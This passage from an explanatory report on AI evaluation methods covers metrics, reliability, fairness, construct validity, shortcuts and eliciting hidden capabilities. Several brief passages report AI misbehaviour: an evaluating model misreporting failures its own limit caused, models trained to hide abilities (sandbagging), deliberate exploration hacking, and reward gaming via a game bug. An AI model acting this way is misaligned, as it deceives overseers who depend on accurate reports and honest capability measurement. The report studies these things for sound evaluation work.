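Monitoring the inputs takes little effort and can reveal new kinds of case, but detecting concept shift requires fresh labels on a random sample of recent cases. The sample must include cases the system cleared as well as those it flagged. A bank that investigates only blocked messages can learn how many of its alarms are false, but not how much fraud it misses.

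The number of labels needed depends mainly on the size of the drop the bank wants to detect. Suppose the bank knows that its filter started at 86%, accepts a 5% risk of a false warning and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real drop. It needs about 410 labelled messages to detect a fall to 81%, and about 2,400 to detect a fall to 84%. If a group makes up a twentieth of its customers, the bank needs twenty times as many randomly sampled messages to monitor that group equally well, or a separate sample from the group.

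Changes in accuracy on rare outcomes take longest to detect. By the same calculation, the Boston hospital would need about 290 patients with sepsis to detect the fall in sensitivity from 65% to 57%. Only 11% of patients develop sepsis, so the hospital would need about 2,600 patients in total, more than the roughly 2,400 a year in the study. The fall in specificity would be detectable after about 290 patients of all kinds, or six weeks. Doctors could therefore learn of the extra false alarms almost a year before they had good evidence of the extra missed cases.

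How often to check a system depends on how fast its performance falls and how much loss its users can tolerate. If the filter loses 5 points a year and the bank can accept a loss of 2, the bank needs to check it about every five months. Few studies report how fast performance falls. Guo and colleagues could not, because their data recorded dates only in three-year blocks. Labels also take time to arrive. If customers report fraud two months after a payment, every warning comes at least two months late.

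More frequent checks produce more false warnings. If nothing changes during a year, twelve monthly tests, each with a 5% risk of a false warning, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. The bank can set a stricter threshold for each test, or label more messages after a first warning before it retrains the filter. It should also run an extra check soon after any event likely to change the messages or their meaning, such as the launch of a new payment app.

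## What different metrics count as success

If 5% of cases are positive, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time but catches no positive cases. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who confuse a metric with the criterion it quantifies, such as correctness, can no longer judge whether the metric suits that criterion.

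### One table, several scores

The table compares the silent detector with one that works, on the same 1,000 cases.

| | Silent detector | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases caught | 0 | 40 |
| Positive cases missed | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 60 |
| Negative cases cleared | 950 | 890 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 94% |
| Precision | undefined | 40% |

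The working detector has the lower accuracy because it makes 70 mistakes and the silent one makes 50. Accuracy gives a missed case and a false alarm equal weight, so it suits claims about tasks where the two are about equally harmful, such as sorting handwritten digits. If one miss is as harmful as 20 false alarms, the silent detector's 50 misses are equivalent to 50 × 20 = 1,000 false alarms, and the working detector's 10 misses and 60 false alarms are equivalent to 10 × 20 + 60 = 260. The working detector is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

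Sensitivity, the share of positive cases caught, fits the claim that a system misses very few positive cases. It leaves out false alarms, so a detector that raises an alarm every time scores 100%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fits the claim that staff can act on an alarm. It leaves out missed cases, so a detector that raised one correct alarm and missed the other 49 positives would also score 100%. Precision also falls when positive cases become rarer, even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

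Many systems produce a risk estimate, and their users choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It measures how well the system ranks cases by risk, but users work at only one threshold. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TREWS, a hospital warning system for sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.97 on its developers' own data and 0.88 in a study of five hospitals, yet its precision was about 27%, so nearly three in four alarms were false.

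The AUROC also stays the same if somebody divides every risk estimate by ten, because the order does not change. Calibration detects that fault. A system is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the cases to which it assigns a 30% risk turn out positive. To measure this for AI agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, group tasks by the agent's stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and results:

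calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N the total, ȳ_b the share the agent got right and c̄_b its average confidence.

Calibration fits the claim that users can take a stated probability at face value. They can then choose a threshold from the costs, because an alarm is worthwhile when the risk exceeds

(cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

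If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the risk threshold for flagging a case is 1/21, or about 5%. But a system that assigned a 5% risk to every case in the table would be perfectly calibrated and still unable to tell any two cases apart, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

A model's calibration can also improve without the model getting better at giving higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, they were not noticeably better at ranking their successes above their failures by confidence, and some of the newest were worse.

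Wrong labels also distort calibration, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. An earlier study found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, calibration improved more clearly than most other measures.

### Who fails, and how badly

A system can average 90% by being right 90% of the time for everyone, or by being right 95% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 45% of the time for the rest. A claim that the system works for everyone therefore requires a separate score for each group. Reporting only the lowest score can mislead, because with many small groups that score is partly bad luck. If a system is right 90% of the time for each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 cases per group, the lowest score will typically be about 82%.

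Averages also conceal rare disasters. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score, and report it separately as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. This is still an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks. A company might happily accept the first agent and refuse the second, particularly if a severe violation means a deleted database. If the worst failures are a thousand times as costly as the mildest, a scale on which they count four times as much cannot represent them. Counts of violations at each level of severity, which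 Rabanser and colleagues also publish, are more useful to a buyer.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A system with a 90% chance of success on each independent try has a 99.999% chance (1 − 0.1⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding all five times. Researchers call the first probability pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of tries.

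*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass@k for work such as brainstorming or writing code, where a person can pick the best of several outputs, and pass^k for agents that work without human supervision.

Evaluators can't work out either quantity from the average success rate across a whole test, so they have to repeat each task. If a system always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 90%. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single tries and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. With a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so its successes were concentrated in tasks it could do dependably.

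The smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of single tries. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. Li and colleagues restored the database before each try, so a company could not reach 89.4% by letting the model try again. In a real business, a failed attempt may already have refunded the wrong order. Many of the failed attempts in the study changed records and then ended normally, with no sign of an error.

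A perfect record does not establish a true success rate of 100%, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. After 20 successes in 20 tries at a task, the failure rate on it could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

An agent's consistency is of little use if it rarely succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate over repeated runs. The score is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. The researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. But the smaller models could also have scored high by failing the same tasks every time.

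### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in November, measures repeated success on much simpler tasks. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, which is what it can do at its best on increasingly hard tasks. People who want to automate work, they say, need to know its floor, or what it does correctly every time. They therefore wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

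The test has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variants, which change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they filtered the variants in a similar way. Four people then tried each original question without tools, and the researchers kept the family only if at least three of them succeeded. Finally, the researchers checked the remaining 251 families for ambiguous questions and wrong answers, and removed 115.

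Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The main score is the chance that a model gets a whole family right, with four tries at each of its four questions, so a single mistake in 16 answers counts as failure. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

[c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3)] / [6 × 5 × 4 × 3].

Five correct answers out of six give 1/3. The score for a family is the product of these chances for its four questions.

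| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all correct | 16 tries at a family, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on whole families. Repeating the same question lowered their average only from 96.9% to 95.5%, and the other ten points came from requiring correct answers to four different questions. A model that answered 95.5% of unrelated questions correctly would get four in a row right 83% of the time, so most of the drop would occur on any test that required four correct answers.

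Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures on these tasks. They estimate that each of the top five was certain to get at least one of its 16 tries at any family right. But a model can meet that standard by solving one question in a family and failing the other three every time. For single questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose only from 97.8% on one try to 97.9% when one success in four was enough. Its few remaining mistakes therefore recur on almost every try, which looks more like a missing ability than carelessness. Across all 18 models, questions that a model never got right accounted for about half of the shortfall on families.

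Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon used little reasoning instead of a lot, its family score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 points on vision.

The practical argument about floors holds whatever causes the failures, because a 16-step process breaks if any step fails. However, the researchers chose questions that models had got wrong, so the figures do not measure how often models fail at everyday requests. The figures also do not show that people are more dependable. People answered 91% of the final original questions correctly, but the researchers did not test them on variants or repeated tries. If a person's mistakes were independent, 91% accuracy would give four correct answers in a row about 69%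 of the time.

The score also depends on how evaluators count refusals. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because the questions are harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### Fairness has no single metric

Some claims cannot be reduced to one metric even in principle. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a fair decision system:

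- Individual fairness: similar people receive similar decisions.
- Demographic parity: the system approves the same share of each group.
- Equalised error rates: the system makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group.

A hypothetical bank receives loan applications from two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 would repay, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups, the bank's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not, so its false positive and false negative rates are the same for each group.

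| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would not repay | 5 | 8 |
| Total approved | 45 | 24 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 89% | 67% |

Demographic parity fails because the bank approves 45% of group A and 24% of group B. Only 20 people in group B would repay, so raising that group's approvals to 45 would give loans to at least 25 people who would not repay. That is at least 31% of group B's non-payers, compared with 10% of group A's. Cutting group A's approvals to 24 instead would turn away at least 26 of the 50 people in that group who would repay.

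The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let b be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of those people whom the model approves, and f the share of non-payers whom it approves. The model approves tb + f(1 − b) of the group. If t and f are the same in both groups, the difference between their approval rates is

(t − f)(b_A − b_B),

which here is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 points. It is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if t equals f, in which case the model's decisions are unrelated to repayment. When repayment rates differ, no informative model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised error rates.

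Equal error rates also conflict with equal precision. The odds that an approved applicant repays are

[b/(1 − b)] × (t/f),

or 8 to 1 in group A and 2 to 1 in group B. With the same t and f in both groups, these odds can match only if the repayment rates match. The exceptions are a model that never approves a non-payer and one that never approves anybody who would repay.

Whether individual fairness conflicts with the other definitions depends on which people count as similar. If people are similar when they have the same chance of repaying, demographic parity will often violate individual fairness, because the bank may have to approve people in one group while rejecting people with equal or better chances in the other. Someone who thinks that past discrimination lowered group B's repayment rate may reject that measure of similarity. A test can therefore support a claim that a system is "fair"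 only if the claim specifies a definition. Equalised error rates fit the claim that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, while demographic parity fits a claim about how loans are shared between groups.

### All-or-nothing scores and sudden jumps

A metric can also change how progress looks over time. Li and colleagues count a business task as passed only if every required condition holds. This suits the claim being tested, because refunding the right amount to the wrong card doesn't help the customer. Partial credit would show how close a failed attempt came to passing.

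The same improvement can look very different under the two kinds of score. If a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵, and the expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p).

| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
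| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of correct answers stays near zero and then shoots up.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric produced the jumps. When they rescored the same GPT-3 outputs on multiplication and addition by how far each was from the right answer, the jumps became smooth improvements. Larger tests also showed that small models already did better than chance, by a margin too small for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics.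 One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the correct option first. The 92% figure would be stronger evidence if it came with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those metrics.

Later work found thresholds that persisted under a smoother metric. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four of 12 tests, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. The same threshold appeared on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam when the researchers used a metric with no cut-off, the probability that a model assigned to the correct option.

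The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues reply that it can improve without progress on the task. With four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to a random one has an average Brier score of 1.5, in the version that sums squared errors over the options. A model that assigns 25% to each option scores 0.75, half the error, although it is no better at identifying the correct answer.

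The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below their cut-off for emergence, despite the jump at the end.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters: models that could add numbers longer than those in training, and models that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose fairly gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump when a run happened to succeed. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. The researchers found similar clusters on MMLU after partly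 resetting and retraining a language model with half a billion parameters, though they did not train large models from scratch.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. Even when it explains a jump, an all-or-nothing score may be the right one for the claim. Someone who needs correct sums gains almost nothing when a model goes from four wrong digits to two, but a great deal when it goes from one to none. Partial credit is more useful for predicting when a model will start getting sums right, because it shows improvement while the share of correct answers is still close to zero.

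## Whether a high score implies the capability

Even a well-chosen metric only summarises what a system did on a test. To conclude from the result that the system has a capability, or lacks it, is an inference. Suppose an evaluator's belief that a system is capable is π before the test, and that capable systems pass with probability t and incapable ones with probability f. After a pass, the belief becomes

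πt / [πt + (1 − π)f],

and after a failure it becomes

π(1 − t) / [π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

The table gives the results for three tests when the prior odds are even (π = 50%).

| Capable systems that pass | Incapable systems that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

A pass on the first test is weak evidence of capability because four in ten incapable systems also pass. A pass on the third test is strong evidence, but half of the capable systems fail it, so a system that fails still has about a one-in-three chance of being capable.

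Leaderboards report neither t nor f. To estimate them, evaluators need some systems whose capability they already know. A bank can learn how well a system detects fraud by investigating payments thoroughly. Nobody has a better measure of "reasoning" or "common sense" to check the test against.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl considered how to validate a test of an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. They called such an attribute a construct. They proposed stating a theory that links the construct to other constructs and to observable behaviour, then checking the theory's predictions. Scores on an anxiety test, for example, should rise before an exam and agree with other measures of anxiety, but correlate only weakly with vocabulary. If a prediction fails, the fault may be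 in the test, the theory or the experiment.

Samuel Messick later argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. He described two main threats to validity. A test may leave out part of the construct, or its scores may depend on something irrelevant to the construct. The irrelevant factor can make the test too easy, as when a cue gives away the answer, or too hard, as when a good mathematician who reads slowly fails a test of long word problems.

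Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues apply these ideas to AI in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). They start with the claim someone wants to make and ask whether it concerns a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, or a construct. Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Someone might claim that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, which is a criterion, or that it can reason about mathematics as well as a human expert, which is a construct and needs much more evidence.

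| Kind of validity | What evaluators would check before claiming "reasoning" from IMO scores |
|---|---|
| Content | Whether the problems cover everything relevant to reasoning |
| Criterion | Whether the scores predict results on other accepted measures |
| Construct | Whether the scores reflect all the components of reasoning and nothing else |
| External | Whether the ability carries over to other settings and formats |
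| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores, such as research narrowing to olympiad problems |

Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a test can fail to support a broad claim and still support a narrow one. They consider the linear algebra claim reasonable on the grounds that olympiad problems often involve university-level techniques. That is doubtful, since IMO problems require only school mathematics. But an evaluator can settle whether the system can do linear algebra by giving it a hundred textbook questions, whereas no similar check exists for "human-level reasoning".

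Freiesleben and Zezulka require a theory and two kinds of evidence for claims about such hidden capabilities. Convergent evidence is agreement with other tests of the same capability, and discriminant evidence is a weaker relation to tests of different capabilities. They also warn against simply giving language models tests designed for people. A person who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly do long division, but that link comes from how people learn and may not hold for a model.

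### What benchmark makers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark papers supply such evidence. They began with 46,114 conference papers, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. The experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its task, its metric and the paper's claims. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is solving school word problems, and its metric is an exact match with the stored answer.

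| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Includes a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares the task with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Only about 41% of the papers defined their subject in a widely accepted way, because 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The 53.4% is a lenient count, because it includes papers that only suggested that their design reflected what users want. The percentages also depend on judgement. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

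In 61.2% of the papers, what was measured had several parts. "Agentic capabilities", for example, may include understanding a request and producing output in a fixed format. A single score does not show which part a failing model lacks. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the parts separately and allowing retries when a model answers in the wrong format.

### Every score assumes a theory of capability

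Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators already rely on a theory of capability when they report an average, whether or not they state it. The usual one is classical test theory, in which an observed score φ is a true score θ plus random error:

φ = θ + ε.

Accuracy treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory allows some questions to be more informative than others, so it can assign different abilities to two models with the same accuracy if they failed different questions.

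A third family, cognitive diagnostic models, treats capability as a list of skills that a system either has or lacks. A system with the skills for a question answers it correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A system without them answers correctly with probability g, by guessing or using a shortcut. For a single question, 1 − s and g are the t and f in the earlier formula.

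Jo and Wilson give "What is 3 + 4 − 1?" as an example of a question that requires both addition and subtraction. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having each skill, independently, with a slip rate s of 10% and a guess rate g of 20%. If both skills are necessary, a correct answer raises the probability that the system can subtract from 50% to 73%. If either skill is enough, because there is more than one way to reach the answer, the probability rises to only 62%. The same correct answer is therefore stronger or weaker evidence of subtraction depending on how the evaluator assumes systems solve the question.

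All these theories came from research on people, and they treat errors as random. Jo and Wilson argue that this is wrong for AI models, because wording, settings and context shift a model's results systematically. For wording alone, they write

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the phrasing of question i and s(xᵢ) is now its effect on the score. They define capability as the average over all natural phrasings, so that the effects of wording cancel out. If a model is right on seven of ten natural phrasings of a question, θᵢ is 0.7, but a benchmark usually has one phrasing and records a 1 or a 0. Over many questions, the average is still about right if the phrasings are typical. It is too high if the benchmark's authors all write in a style that models handle unusually well, and adding more questions in that style does not help. The definition also leaves evaluators to decide which phrasings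 are natural, which depends on who will use the system.

### When different benchmarks agree

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suggests that combining many benchmarks meant to measure mathematical reasoning might cancel out their individual flaws, but points out a serious complication. Large models do better than small ones on almost everything, so scores on unrelated benchmarks rise together. Statistical methods for finding a common cause of the scores therefore tend to misidentify model size as a capability.

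Suppose a mathematics benchmark and a reading benchmark each have a correlation of 0.9 with model size. Even if they have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If evaluators observe 0.85, the correlation left after accounting for size is

(0.85 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) = 0.21.

The agreement looked impressive but mostly reflected model size. Subtracting the effect of size can remove too much, though, because a larger model may really be better at mathematics. Kearns therefore proposes a "structured capabilities" model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect scores with some measurement error. Kearns's model was fitted to results from a public leaderboard of open models. It predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than methods based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. It also removed a dominant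 factor that seemed to represent size.

This helps separate capabilities from size, but a person still names the capabilities by looking at which benchmarks group together. Combining benchmarks also cancels only independent errors. If every benchmark is multiple-choice, and models can often pick the right option without understanding the question, averaging their scores doesn't remove that error.

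### Shortcuts

Shortcuts raise f, the chance that an incapable system passes. They are a worse problem than guessing because a longer test does not reduce their effect. On 20 questions with four options each, a system that guesses has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 12 or more right. A system that relies on a cue that is right 70% of the time will score around 70% however many questions the evaluators add.

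In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues examined SNLI, a test of language inference. Each item has two sentences, and the system must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Workers had written each second sentence to fit a requested relation, and their wording followed patterns. To contradict a caption about people playing outdoors, for instance, a worker might write that nobody was outside. Although the task is impossible without the first sentence, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the second sentences alone was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. The best of three models given both sentences scored 86.5% on the whole test but 72.7% on the items that the one-sentence classifier got wrong.

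The same year, John Zech and colleagues found a shortcut in chest X-rays. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in images from two sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1% did. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from these sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Networks could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time, partly from features such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Ranking the images by source alone would have given an AUROC of 0.861.

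Researchers trained those systems on data with the same cues as the test. A general-purpose model gets less direct practice with any one benchmark's cues, so the results from 2018 may not apply to it. But the answers can also contain cues. In 2025, Pavel Chizhov and colleagues replaced the questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, with the filler text "Lorem ipsum". More than 65% of the language models' predictions stayed the same.

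*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that benchmark scores combine memorised material, real generalisation and reliance on surface patterns. Models were more sensitive to rewording on the more contaminated material. This makes memorisation and shortcuts hard to separate, because rewording a question can disrupt both a memory of it and a shortcut that depends on its wording. There is good evidence that current models use shortcuts, but nobody can yet say how much of a leading model's score comes from them.

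### Three controls

The easiest control is to remove the input that should matter, such as the first sentence in SNLI or the question in HellaSwag. If systems still do much better than chance, the test contains a shortcut. This does not prove that a particular model uses the shortcut when it sees the whole item, because the model may be able to solve it with or without the shortcut. The items to examine are then those that systems cannot solve without the removed input.

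Evaluators learn more about a model from pairs of cases that differ by only a few words, chosen so that the right answer changes but the suspected cue does not. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen suspected that models judged one sentence to follow from another whenever the two shared the same words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" shares its main words with "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. BERT, a leading model at the time, was nearly always right when the second sentence did follow from the first. When it did not, BERT mostly scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

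Evaluators should score such items in pairs. A system that relies entirely on the cue gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets 50% of the items right but none of the pairs. A system that guesses at random between two answers gets 25% of the pairs right on average. Evaluators also need to include changes that don't affect the correct answer, such as a different name in an arithmetic word problem. Otherwise, a system could do well by changing its answer whenever the text changes.

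The third control is to test the same ability in a new format. Epoch AI describes a test of whether models can play Slay the Spire, a strategy game that has been out for almost a decade and is widely discussed online (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers also tested models on the sequel, released in 2026, to find out how much they relied on their knowledge of the original. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel.

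GPT-6 Astra's higher win rate in the sequel means little by itself, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. Human results show roughly how much easier. Top players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel, so their odds of winning are 3.4 times as high in the sequel. GPT-6 Astra's odds are 2.6 times as high. The model may therefore have benefited a little from knowing the older game, but most of its skill carried over.

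When results on a new test format disagree with those on older ones, evaluators still have to decide which test is at fault. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that models' results on tasks in constructed languages did not match their scores on established benchmarks. The paper rejects the possibility that the new tasks measure something else, because it regards abstraction based on meaning as a necessary part of reasoning, and suggests that the benchmarks may be at fault instead. This argument is incomplete because a test can require an essential part of reasoning and also an irrelevant skill, such as keeping track of an unfamiliar grammar over a long prompt. Evaluators would need to test that skill separately to rule it out as the cause of the mismatch.

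### Failures that hide a capability

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence (what someone is able to do) from performance (what they do on a given occasion). Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965 for speakers who know their language but stumble over words when tired. A test measures performance, which can fall short of an AI model's competence because of how the evaluators set up the test.

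The prompt is the best-known reason a model scores below its capability. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic word problems. When they added the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the same model solved 78.7%. An evaluator who had used only the first prompt would have badly underestimated what the model could do. Current models usually reason step by step without such a phrase, but they can still score too low if they lack a necessary tool, run out of time or are allowed too little reasoning.

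GPT-6 Astra made this mistake as an evaluator. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' capabilities, when its own limit had caused them.

Better software around a model can also change its results. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, as well as a paid professional. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges accepted 15.8% of the projects by Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. But the newer models had better supporting software, so some of the increase may reflect ability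 that earlier models had but could not use. Measuring how much would require running the older models with the new software.

People defending a model can use the distinction between competence and performance as an excuse, blaming any failure on the prompt. Which test conditions count should depend on the claim being made about the model. A company whose staff will type short, careless requests needs to know how well the model handles them. A regulator who wants to know whether criminals could use a model to break into a network has to allow for skilled users with good tools who can try many times.

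### Training the model on the task first

If poor prompting or deliberate underperformance might explain a failure, evaluators can fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of the task before testing it. The argument is that training pushes the model towards correct answers, so some training should bring out an ability it already has. A model that still fails probably lacks the ability.

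Invented figures show how fine-tuning changes what a test result implies. Suppose that half of the models being tested are capable, and that before fine-tuning 60% of capable models and 5% of incapable ones pass. A model that fails then has a 30% chance of being capable, and one that passes has a 92% chance. After fine-tuning, 95% of the models that already had the ability pass, but so do 25% of those that lacked it, because they learned the task from the examples. A failure is now much stronger evidence that the model lacked the ability before training, since it leaves only a 6% chance that the model had it. A pass is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability, because the chance is now 79% instead of 92%.

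Whether a pass after training is misleading depends on the claim it is used to support. If a developer plans to publish a model's parameters, anyone will be able to fine-tune it, so an ability that takes a few hundred examples to teach may be as worrying as one the model already had.

How much a failure proves also depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply examples of correct work for the model to imitate. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested this method on models they had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A few good examples were often enough to recover the hidden ability completely. This supports the argument, although a model that researchers trained to hide an ability may be easier to unlock than one that came to hide it in some other way.

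Reinforcement learning needs no examples, because a grader rewards the model's own successful attempts. But a model that never tries the right action is never rewarded for it, so it doesn't learn it. It might avoid the action on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking, or might never come across it. A failure after reinforcement learning is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability than a failure after supervised fine-tuning. A high score can also mislead. In 2018, a program trained to score points in the arcade game Qbert got enormous scores by exploiting a bug, without becoming a good player in the ordinary sense.

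The argument for supervised fine-tuning is sound for short tasks that people can demonstrate, such as answering chemistry questions. It is weaker for tasks that take weeks or that nobody knows how to do, because good examples are scarce or do not exist. The method can show only what a model is able to do, not whether it would do it without the fine-tuning, because the training changes the model's behaviour.

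### Two models with similar scores

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with performance on its own staff's work. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Mantell and Stewart report that, for the October 2026 round of its work test, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and study design. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would have, and one attempt without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had similar index scores, 166 and 169, and each met 65% of the requirements in the work test.

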